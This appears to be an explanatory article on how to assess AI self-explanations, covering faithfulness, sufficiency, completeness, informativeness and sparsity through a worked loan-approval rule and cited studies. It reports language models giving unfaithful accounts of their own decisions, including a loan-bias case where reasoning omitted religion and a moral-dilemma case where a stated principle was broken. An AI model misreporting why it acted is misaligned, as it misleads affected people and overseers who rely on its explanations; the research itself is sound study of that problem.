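# Completeness, informativeness, sufficiency and sparsity of AI self-explanations

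## What is a self-explanation, and what is an explanation property?

A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give fluent replies when asked why they gave an answer, and many write out their reasoning before answering. Explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining what models do, developed around a different approach, in which a separate procedure probes the model from outside and works out what its output depended on.

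Suppose a language model approves a loan application and someone asks why. An analyst can answer from outside the model by computing a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. SHAP, a common method with a scoring rule from game theory, replaces the entries in the application (income, loan amount and so on) with values from typical applications. It then restores them one at a time in a random order and records how far the model's estimate moves with each. An entry's score is the average of its movements over several orders. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to three small open models, using 250 real loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. With 21 entries per application, four random orders and five sets of replacement values, explaining one decision took about 440 runs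 of the model.

Asking the model takes much less computation. AlMarri and colleagues also asked each model whether a given entry would help or hurt an application, and all three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income) counts against the borrower. But SHAP showed that higher ratios raised the estimate of repayment made by Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much the same team, tested four small models on three financial tasks. It compared the direction each model stated for a feature (positive, negative or neutral) with the direction in its SHAP scores, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When the models also had to give a rationale, average agreement ranged from 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

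These figures are an imperfect measure of self-knowledge because the prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", which a model can answer from general knowledge about lending, without reference to its own behaviour. The SHAP values are also estimates, here from only four orderings. Still, the mismatch suggests that a model's sensible statement about loans is weak evidence of how it makes loan decisions.

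In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, act as a loan officer on pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other, without citing religion in its reasoning for either decision. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval, though the ratio was the same.

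One such pair provides little evidence, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. So the researchers ran 2,500 applications and compared how often the verdict changed in each direction. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, far more than chance would produce. The effect is small, and religion made no difference for most applicants. But in about seven of eight cases where the verdict changed, the model's reasoning didn't mention religion.

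### Forms of self-explanation

What Claude Sonnet 4 wrote was a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Self-explanations take other forms too. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, use the example of a film review: "The movie was boring but visually ok." A model that labels this review negative could explain the label in any of these ways:

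- Highlighted words: the model marks "boring" as the word that mattered.
- A reason written after the answer: "Negative. The reviewer found the film boring."
- A chain of thought: "The reviewer was bored and had only faint praise for the visuals, so the complaint outweighs the praise. Negative."
- A counterfactual explanation, meaning a changed input that would have led the model to a different output: "With 'great' in place of 'boring', the label would have been positive."

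The forms differ in how much they commit the model to. A counterfactual predicts how the model will label an edited review, and anyone can check this by feeding that review back in. A researcher can check highlighted words in a similar way, by deleting them and seeing whether the label changes. A free-text reason such as "The reviewer found the film boring" is looser, because it leaves open whether the remark about the visuals affected the label. However, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the restricted form that makes highlights easy to measure also limits what they can convey about a decision.

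Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these texts should not be called explanations because they do not accurately describe the mechanism that produced the output. This makes accuracy part of the definition. In ordinary usage, a wrong explanation is still an explanation, and studies of self-explanation generally follow that usage. They call a text a self-explanation because the model wrote it, and treat its accuracy as something to test.

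### Two other uses of "self-explainable"

Some researchers call a network "self-explainable" if it is trained to output an explanation, such as a subset of its input, with each prediction. The explanation is part of a self-explaining network's design, so engineers can build a property they want, such as a cap on the number of highlighted words, into the training. A language model, by contrast, explains itself because someone prompts it to or because it learned to write reasoning in general.

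Designing a model to explain itself does not guarantee useful explanations, though. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes a sentiment classifier for texts that all contain a comma and a full stop. An explainer could highlight the comma whenever the verdict is positive and the full stop whenever it is negative. The highlights would match the verdicts perfectly but would not show a reader what in the text was positive or negative. Researchers have found this kind of behaviour in self-explainable graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules.

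Engineers use the term differently for self-adaptive systems, which are machines and software that adjust their own behaviour while running. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Only 24 of the 105 papers in their review met that definition. They excluded methods that only rank features, such as SHAP, because they reasoned that users would still have to work out the reason for the behaviour themselves.

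This engineering sense also allows one system to explain another. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) explicitly permits this, and gives the example of a smart-home app that explains a smart coffee machine's behaviour to the residents. With a language model, the same model makes the decision and writes the account of it, and much of the dispute is about whether it has any information about its own decision to draw on.

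### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most assessments of self-explanations use two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

An example from Siegel and colleagues shows how much these can differ. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% of its probability on "neutral", meaning that the sentence doesn't determine whether he is, and explained that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model put 93.8% on "yes" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

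The second explanation is plausible on its own, but it is unfaithful, because the man was sweeping both times and only the colour of the building changed. A faithful explanation would have had to mention the colour, and most readers would have found it implausible.

People can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but their verdicts depend on what they know. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical language may convince a lay reader, while a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Judging faithfulness requires finding out what the model actually responded to, normally by changing the input and running the model again.

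Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and they give several reasons to doubt their faithfulness. A model writes its explanation by the same process it uses to predict, without access to information about how it reached the prediction (an argument they take from Sarkar). Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction. Finally, models flatter users and make things up, including in their explanations. *Mind the Gap* provides experimental support, using highlighted words and counterfactuals from models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. These self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' own reasoning.

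Lack of access probably doesn't mean that models can report nothing true about their decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models and found that an observer language model predicted a model's behaviour on related inputs better after seeing that model's explanation than after seeing its answer alone. Self-explanations therefore seem "questionably faithful" rather than "never faithful".

### Reasoning that causes an answer and reasoning that describes it

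Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in a chain of thought. Causal faithfulness means that the model's answer depends on the reasoning text, and explanatory faithfulness means that the text accurately describes how the model reached its decision. A reason written after the answer cannot have caused it, but it may still describe the decision correctly.

Researchers use different experiments to test whether reasoning causes an answer and whether it describes the decision. To test the first, they alter the reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues describe how Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the text off partway through, or planting mistakes in it, and checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the text probably had little effect on it. To test the second, researchers alter the input and check whether the explanation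 reflects the change that affected the decision.

A chain of thought can pass the causal test but fail the descriptive one. Claude Sonnet 4's text on the loan may well have led to its verdict, since the model could hardly approve the loan after writing that the debt ratio was insurmountable. But the text doesn't show why the model chose "insurmountable" in one case and "outweighed" in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues make the general point that even when a model needs its reasoning text to solve a task, the text need not contain all the information the model uses.

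Mayne and colleagues expect the causal sense to become less important, because more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They conclude that accurate description matters whether or not the text caused anything. That seems right for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what counted against the application and has little interest in the order in which the model wrote things.

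### What a verdict of "faithful" leaves out

An explanation property is any respect in which explanations differ and can be assessed. Faithfulness and plausibility are two of many such properties. Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether they concern the explanation's content, its presentation or its user, in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*. Van Der Maden, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) propose six categories in *LLM Self-Explanations as Design Material*. They say that researchers routinely vary the length, tone, confidence and structure of self-explanations without agreed names for these properties, so nobody can compare the findings.

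Describing an explanation's content takes more than one property because explanations leave things out. Kunz and Kuhlmann, in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, found this selectivity in the explanations that language models generate, and suggest that models pick it up from the human explanations in their training data. Selectivity is not a fault in itself, since an explanation of a loan decision that went through every entry in the application would be tedious and not very helpful. But a selective explanation can be entirely true and still select the wrong details.

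If we grant that the debt-to-income ratio influenced both of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, then what the model wrote about it is true. But the explanation omits the only difference between the two applications. It also doesn't determine the outcome, because the model gave the same ratio as a reason for a rejection and for an approval, so a reader who knew only the ratio could not predict the decision.

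Newer models can fail in the same way. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma by saying that it does not take active measures that cause harm. When the genders in the dilemma were swapped, it chose the active measure. Neither explanation mentions gender. This is a single example, but in it the model's stated principle did not determine its next decision.

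An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by including so much that the reader can't identify the cause. In 2023 Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test in which an explanation fails if inserting a word changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention that word. Siegel and colleagues observe that a model can get a perfect score by repeating its entire input as the explanation. The repeated input includes the word that changed the answer, but the reader can't tell which word that was.

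XAI researchers describe these failures with four properties. Completeness is the degree to which an explanation covers everything that influenced the output. Sufficiency is the degree to which what the explanation states determines the model's output when everything else may vary. Informativeness is how much an explanation reduces a given reader's uncertainty about the model's behaviour. Sparsity is how few factors an explanation names or changes. An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. The copied-out input mentions every word but is not sparse. "Because of the debt-to-income ratio" is very sparse because it names only one factor, but for Claude Sonnet 4 it is neither complete nor sufficient.

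Completeness, informativeness, sufficiency and sparsity are familiar standards for explanations from outside the model. Most research on self-explanations has covered only faithfulness and plausibility, though some has incidentally measured one of the four under another name. For instance, the test with inserted words is called a faithfulness test, although it detects omissions. The questions are why researchers have examined the four properties so unevenly in self-explanations, and how self-explanations perform on each one where someone has checked.

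## What do completeness, informativeness, sufficiency and sparsity mean?

Each of these words has several definitions in XAI, and an explanation can meet one definition of a word without meeting another definition of the same word. The differences are easiest to see with a model small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and low debt, or if the applicant has a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't. As a formula:

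approve = (income high AND debt low) OR guarantor

The form also asks which of two postcodes the applicant lives in, but the model ignores the answer. The model approves a loan for one applicant who has a high income, low debt and a guarantor. Either route to approval would have been enough on its own, so there is more than one true explanation of the decision.

A reader who knows the rule but has seen only part of the application can still work out the chance of approval by treating each unseen feature as an independent coin flip. Before the reader has seen any features, the chance is 5/8, because half of all applicants have a guarantor and a quarter of the other half have both a high income and low debt. Learning that the income is high raises the chance to 3/4, because an applicant without a guarantor then needs only low debt. Learning that the debt is low has the same effect. Learning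 that the applicant has a guarantor raises the chance to 1, and so does learning that the income is high and the debt is low. Learning the postcode leaves it at 5/8.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The strictest definition of sufficiency comes from logic. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a classifier as a logical formula. A sufficient reason for a decision is then a set of the input's characteristics that guarantees the decision, whatever the other characteristics might have been. Write x for the application, S for the set of features in the explanation, and z for values of all the other features. S is sufficient when

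f(xₛ, z) = f(x) for every z

The loan decision has two sufficient reasons, {guarantor} and {income high, debt low}. High income alone is not sufficient, because the model rejects an applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth also require a sufficient reason to be minimal, so that dropping any part of it would mean it no longer guarantees the decision. This rules out {guarantor, postcode}, because the postcode can be dropped. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that other researchers call a sufficient reason a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation.

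Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, cite Darwiche and Hirth for the term but drop the minimality requirement. For them {guarantor, postcode} is a sufficient reason, and so is the entire application. They distinguish three kinds of sufficiency, which differ in the values that the unnamed features may take:

- Baseline sufficiency: the model's top answer stays the same when one fixed set of stand-in values replaces the unnamed features. For text, the stand-in might be a placeholder that marks a missing word.
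- Robust sufficiency: the top answer stays the same for every set of values within a chosen distance of the original input.
- Probabilistic sufficiency: the top answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the unnamed features vary at random, or Pr[f(xₛ, z) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ.

Baseline sufficiency depends heavily on the choice of stand-in. If the stand-in applicant has a low income, high debt and no guarantor, the minimal baseline-sufficient sets are the same two that logic gives. If the stand-in has low debt, high income is baseline-sufficient on its own. If the stand-in has a guarantor, even an explanation that names no features is baseline-sufficient, because the stand-in's values already secure the loan.

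Under the probabilistic version, high income is sufficient at δ = 1/4, because three quarters of high-income applicants in the coin-flip population get the loan. That fraction would change with a different pool of applicants. Whether 3/4 is good enough is a matter of choice. Bassan and colleagues recommend the stricter, robust version for safety-critical systems, where a single exception may be crucial.

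For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned sufficiency into a score. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each correct answer. To score a model's own highlighted words, r, the researchers look at its probability for the answer it originally gave. They compare m(x), the probability given the whole text, with the probability given only the highlighted words and the probability given everything else:

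sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means the model stays about as confident with the highlighted words alone. For comprehensiveness a high score is good, because removing words that mattered should make the model less confident. On film reviews, the words that the attribution method LIME ranked highest scored 0.093 for sufficiency and 0.187 for comprehensiveness. Words in a random order scored 0.330 and 0.058. (These are averages over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.)

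Sufficiency scores can also be negative. On articles about clinical trials, one method's selections scored −0.138, so the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the full article.

The ERASER score is much weaker than a logical guarantee because it tests only one alternative to the full text, in which the unhighlighted words are missing, whereas logical sufficiency covers every alternative. It is similar to baseline sufficiency, but it measures the change in the model's confidence rather than whether the label changes. If removing the unhighlighted words lowers a model's confidence in one of two labels from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same, so the highlighted words are baseline-sufficient, but the ERASER score is 0.39, which is poor.

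These definitions share the idea that the named features should keep the output the same. Bassan and colleagues' sufficient reason, for example, is a subset of features that "ensures the prediction of a classifier remains constant". Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) use "sufficiency" differently in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, a study of image classifiers. They interpret it as "an explanation's ability to provide enough information to make it actionable". They adapted the term from a 1993 list of requirements for explaining expert systems, and they promote sufficiency by generating several different counterfactuals for each image.

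For the loan, "the applicant has a guarantor" is sufficient in Bassan and colleagues' sense, but a developer trying to repair the model would learn little from it about the role of income or debt. Bender and colleagues' approach would instead favour a set of altered applications, one with no guarantor and a low income, and another with no guarantor and high debt. A claim that a method gives "sufficient" explanations could refer to either sense.

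Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. The loan application's sufficient reasons, {guarantor} and {income high, debt low}, share no characteristic, so none is necessary. The applicant would still get the loan without the guarantor, because of the high income and low debt, or with high debt, because of the guarantor.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, handle such cases by letting features be jointly necessary. Their necessary reasons correspond to what other researchers call contrastive explanations. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) describes a necessary reason as a minimal set of features that flips the decision if changed in the right way. The loan decision has two necessary reasons, {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}.

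Even Darwiche's usage had changed by then. In the 2020 paper with Hirth, a decision has a "necessary reason" only if its necessary characteristics are also its only sufficient reason. The loan has no necessary reason by that definition, but two by the 2022 definition.

### Completeness

Researchers use "completeness" both for a rule about adding up feature scores and for how fully an explanation covers what influenced a decision. An explanation can satisfy the rule and still leave out some influences.

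The adding-up rule, additive completeness, is a property of feature attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called Integrated Gradients that satisfies it. The method starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. At each point along the way it measures how strongly the output F responds to a small change in each feature. A feature's score is the accumulated response, multiplied by how far the feature moved:

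IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to the change in output:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

SHAP follows the same rule. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls it local accuracy and writes it as f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, where φ₀ is the expected output with no features known. Game theorists call it efficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats all three terms as names for one property.

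SHAP's averages over random orders are estimates of Shapley values, which have an exact formula. If n is the number of features and v(S) is the expected output once the features in S are known, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

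For the loan, the postcode never changes the chance of approval, so its score is 0 and only the order of the other three features matters. In a third of orders, the guarantor comes first and raises the chance from 5/8 to 1, a gain of 3/8. In another third, it comes second, when the chance is already 3/4, and adds 1/4. When it comes last, it adds nothing. Its average gain is therefore 5/24. High income adds 1/8 when it comes first (a third of orders) and 1/4 when it comes after low debt but before the guarantor (a sixth of orders). Its average is 1/12, and low debt has the same average. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between 5/8 and 1.

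Integrated Gradients can reproduce these numbers. Let i, d and g be the probabilities that the income is high, the debt is low and there is a guarantor. The chance of approval is then F = g + id − gid, which is differentiable. Moving all three probabilities from 1/2 to 1 gives 5/24 for the guarantor and 1/12 each for income and debt.

But the scores change with the starting point. If we start from an applicant with a low income, high debt and no guarantor, they become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1. If we start from the same applicant but with a guarantor, all three scores are 0, because the model would have approved that applicant too, so there is no change in output to share out. Additive completeness holds in every case, even though in the last one the explanation gives no credit to any of the three features that could have helped secure the loan.

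Sarpong and Commey state that, in general, when the output differs from the baseline output, additive completeness guarantees only that at least one feature gets a nonzero score, not that every feature that mattered gets one. In their example, the output is the product of two numbers, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets the first number to 1 and the second to 0, the second gets all the credit, even though the product depends on both.

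Sundararajan and colleagues give another case, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley-style averaging splits it equally. Both answers satisfy the rule, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective". They describe the rule as a sanity check and never claim that it ensures coverage. They consider it most useful where someone uses the model's output as a number, as in setting an insurance premium.

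Additive completeness also applies only to the full list of scores. A reader who sees only the guarantor's 5/24 is missing the other 1/6 needed to reach 3/8. Most self-explanations are prose without scores, so applying the rule to them requires first asking the model for numbers.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses "completeness" in a broader sense. It lists twelve properties of good explanations, called Co-12 because their names all begin with "Co", and uses them to sort the evaluation methods in 361 XAI papers. In Co-12, correctness means that the explanation is "nothing but the truth" about the model, which other researchers call faithfulness. Completeness means that the explanation is "the whole truth", and it has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal workings the explanation describes.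 Output-completeness is how fully it covers the model's output, which researchers can measure by how well the explanation agrees with the model's predictions.

Suppose the bank's model is a neural network that learned to behave exactly like the loan rule. The rule predicts every one of the network's decisions, so it is fully output-complete, but its reasoning-completeness is low because it contains nothing about the network's internal calculations. A printout of every operation and parameter would be fully reasoning-complete, but no loan applicant could use it. Nauta and colleagues therefore advise balancing completeness against compactness. They also note that researchers often assess reasoning-completeness only qualitatively.

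Output-completeness comes close to what other researchers call sufficiency. "The applicant has a guarantor" accounts fully for the output on this application, though it omits two features that would have secured the loan by themselves. Calling it complete would be misleading if the aim is to find out what influenced the model. For self-explanations, coverage of influences is the more useful sense. If C is the set of features that influenced the output and E is the set that the explanation names, a simple measure is

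coverage = (number of features in both E and C) / (number of features in C)

It is hard to decide what belongs in C. Changing features in combination is a better test than changing them one at a time. For this loan, changing any single feature leaves the output the same, so under the second test C would be empty and there would be nothing to cover. Under the first, C contains income, debt and guarantor, because each makes a difference in some combination, but not the postcode, which never does. "The applicant has a guarantor" then covers one of the three influences.

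ERASER's comprehensiveness score has the same weakness as the one-at-a-time test. DeYoung and colleagues intended it to measure whether the highlighted words include everything the prediction needed. In the loan example, a deleted feature can be treated as unknown. Deleting the guarantor leaves income and debt, which still secure approval, so {guarantor} scores 1 − 1 = 0, and {postcode} also scores 0. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that could have secured the loan on its own from one the model doesn't use.

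Darwiche and Hirth avoid the problem by defining the complete reason for a decision as all of its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the loan, the complete reason is "a high income and low debt, or a guarantor". It leaves out the postcode because no sufficient reason contains it. Here the complete reason happens to match the model's whole rule, but in general it covers only the sufficient reasons that apply to this applicant.

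A complete reason can contain information that is missing from a single sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji give the example of Luna, who applies to an academic programme. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. There are four sufficient reasons for admitting her. One is that she passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Someone who read only that reason couldn't tell whether she could have been admitted without the rich hometown. All four reasons include it, so Luna would have been rejected if she had come from somewhere poorer, and Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased.

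### Informativeness

Information theory measures a reader's uncertainty by entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Y is the model's output, and p(y) is the probability the reader gives to each possible value. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Before learning anything, the reader gives approval a probability of 5/8 and has 0.954 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the income is high raises the probability to 3/4 and cuts the uncertainty to 0.811 bits, so the reader gains 0.143 bits of information. Learning about the guarantor removes all the uncertainty.

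These gains belong to one applicant. To rate a type of explanation across many applicants, researchers can use mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty over everything the explanation E might have contained:

I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E)

Reporting an applicant's income is worth only 0.049 bits by this measure, about a third of the gain for this applicant, because the measure also includes the case where the income is low. Learning that the income is low would put the probability of approval at 1/2 and raise the uncertainty to a full bit. Reporting whether there is a guarantor is worth 0.549 bits.

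How much information a fact gives also depends on what the reader already knows. Low debt gives 0.143 bits to someone who knows nothing else about the application. It gives 0.811 bits to someone who knows that the income is high, because the two facts together determine the decision, and 0 bits to someone who knows about the guarantor. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start their definition from counterfactual explanations but argue that whether an explanation is good also depends on the listener's prior belief in each fact it could offer.

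Mutual information with the output has a drawback as a measure of self-explanations. Someone who asks why the model approved a loan normally already knows that it did, so an explanation can't reduce their uncertainty about that output. They lack knowledge of the model that would help them predict its other decisions.

Suppose the reader has seen the whole application and the approval, and thinks two rules equally likely. One is the true rule, and the other ignores guarantors and approves only applicants with a high income and low debt. Both rules approve this applicant. If the reader learns that the guarantor alone was sufficient, they can eliminate the second rule, which gives them one bit of information. Learning that income and debt were sufficient eliminates neither rule, because it is true under both. So two explanations that are equally sufficient for this decision can differ in how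 much they reveal about the model. All these calculations also assume that the reader works out every consequence of each fact, which people often fail to do.

### Sparsity

Sparsity looks like the simplest of the four properties, since it only requires counting the features an explanation names or, in a counterfactual explanation, the features it changes.

The two counts can differ for the same decision. One feature, the guarantor, is enough to explain the approval, but the smallest counterfactual has to change two features, by removing the guarantor and either lowering the income or raising the debt. For an applicant with a low income, high debt and no guarantor, adding a guarantor is enough to reverse the rejection, but a sufficient reason for the rejection has to include two facts, the missing guarantor and either the low income or the high debt. It therefore makes little sense to say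 that one decision has a sparser explanation than another without specifying the form of explanation.

Sparsity is also easy to confuse with conciseness. A sparse explanation mentions few features, however many words it uses. Three paragraphs about only the guarantor would be sparse but long, while "Income, debt, guarantor, postcode" is four words long and names every feature on the form. Nauta and colleagues combine sparsity and conciseness in a property called compactness, under which explanations should be "sparse, short and not redundant".

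A minimal sufficient reason is not always the smallest one. {income high, debt low} is minimal because neither half is sufficient alone, but {guarantor} is smaller. Bassan and colleagues aim for the smallest sufficient set. With four features, anyone can check all 16 subsets, but the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. They prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even under baseline sufficiency, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Robust and probabilistic sufficiency make the problem even harder. This is partly why they argue for training a network to output small sets directly. Because the number of selected features is difficult to train against, they instead penalise the sum of the scores the network uses to select features.

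For counterfactuals, minimality usually means the smallest distance from the original input, which can conflict with sparsity. Bender and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a person that a classifier places on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The nearest image on the other side might differ by a faint change to many unrelated pixels. Bender and colleagues prefer a clear change to the mouth, which is larger but involves only one feature that people recognise. Sparsity in this sense counts recognisable features, such as the mouth or a hat, rather than pixels.

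Counting features also doesn't measure how many cases an explanation covers. Suppose the form asks for income in pounds and the applicant earns £52,000. An explanation could mention "an income of £52,000" or "an income over £40,000". Both name one feature, but the second, if true, applies to many more applicants. *Logic for Explainable AI* makes a similar point about sufficient reasons, where a weaker condition that still guarantees the decision conveys more information about it.

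The names of these properties vary, as do their measures. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 reviews of XAI and lists the properties each one uses to classify evaluation methods. The reviews' terms include "sparsity", "simplicity", "complexity" and "compactness", while *Unifying VXAI* uses "parsimony" in its own framework. Two of the reviews treat completeness as part of fidelity, whereas Nauta and colleagues list it separately from correctness.

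### How the properties constrain one another

The table scores several explanations of the loan on each measure to show which properties occur together. Unnamed or deleted features count as unknown. The last column gives the uncertainty left for a reader who knows the rule and learns only the named facts.

| Features named | Number named | ERASER sufficiency (lower is better) | ERASER comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Influences covered | Uncertainty left (bits) |
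|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.954 |
| Income | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.811 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Income, debt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Income, debt, guarantor | 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| All four | 4 | 0 | 3/8 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Copying out the whole application, the trick that passes the inserted-word test, also gets the best possible result in every column here except the number of features named. This follows from the definitions, because holding every feature fixed also fixes the output of a deterministic model, and a list of all the features includes every one that mattered.

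Full coverage implies sufficiency, provided the explanation gives the features' values as well as their names, because an explanation that includes every feature from every sufficient reason must contain at least one of those reasons in full. But an explanation can be sufficient without full coverage, as {guarantor} shows. This also happens when people explain judgements. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the passages people marked are generally sufficient for a judgement but don't always include all the supporting evidence, so for some datasets they had to collect a second, exhaustive set of markings.

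A logically sufficient explanation stays sufficient when features are added, because it guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. Probabilistic sufficiency can fall as features are added. Suppose a model approves an applicant with low debt, a low income and a guarantor. Given only the low debt, the probability of approval is 3/4. Given the low income as well, it falls to 1/2. A more complete explanation can therefore be less sufficient, though also including the guarantor would raise the probability again.

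Sufficiency and informativeness coincide when an explanation leaves no uncertainty about the output. If the named features guarantee the output of a deterministic model, the reader gives that output a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Conversely, if no uncertainty remains, the named features must fix the output for every input that could actually occur. When some uncertainty remains, the two can differ, because sufficiency depends only on how certain the output is after the explanation, while informativeness also depends on how certain the reader was before. For example, if a model approves 95% of applications, an explanation that names no features is already sufficient with probability 0.95, but it conveys no information because the reader already expected approval with that probability.

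Perfect sufficiency also doesn't imply zero uncertainty if the model isn't deterministic, and language models usually aren't. If a language model approves a given application nine times out of ten, even a reader who sees the entire prompt still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next answer, and no explanation drawn from that prompt can remove it.

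## Are self-explanations sufficient for the decisions they explain?

Researchers first applied ERASER's two tests to the explanations that language models give. One test keeps only the highlighted words and the other deletes them, which makes the second closer to a test of necessity than of sufficiency.

### Removing and keeping highlighted words

ERASER's versions of these tests need the model's probability for its answer. Many language models return only text to outside users, and they often decline to answer when crucial information is missing. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues on these obstacles and use the refusals as a test. They asked a model to list the words needed to tell whether a film review was positive or negative, and replaced those words with a "redacted" marker. They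 then had the model label the remaining text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown, using a new chat session so that the earlier conversation couldn't influence the reply. The list passed if the model could no longer classify the review.

Madsen and colleagues ran this test on five open models (two sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B) and four datasets, and tested counterfactuals as well. The results depended on both the task and the model. For the largest Llama 2, the word lists worked only on one set of reading questions and on a task about whether one passage follows from another, while its counterfactuals worked only on film reviews. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, Mistral with word lists, and Falcon 40B with its own redactions. They concluded that self-explanations can't be trusted in general. These are all 2023 models, so the rankings are weak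 evidence about current ones.

A pass on this test shows that the model needed the listed words to reach its answer, but those words might not be enough by themselves. Suppose the whole review is "The plot was not good", and the model labels it negative but lists only "good". Redacting that word leaves "The plot was not", which a careful model would label "unknown", so the list passes. But given only "good", the model would probably label the review positive.

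A model could also easily pass the test by redacting everything, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see models do this. They discarded every case the model had classified wrongly, because a mistaken first answer can make a counterfactual seem to work when the model has changed nothing. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the results don't cover explanations of mistakes, which are often the ones people most want.

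A more recent paper, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), ran both the keeping and the deleting test, on whole sentences. Here a model had written something from a source text, and the explanation was a selection of sentences from that source. The researchers gave the model only the selected sentences and measured how closely its new output matched a target sentence from the original output. They did the same with the unselected sentences and subtracted:

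gap = match with selected sentences − match with unselected sentences

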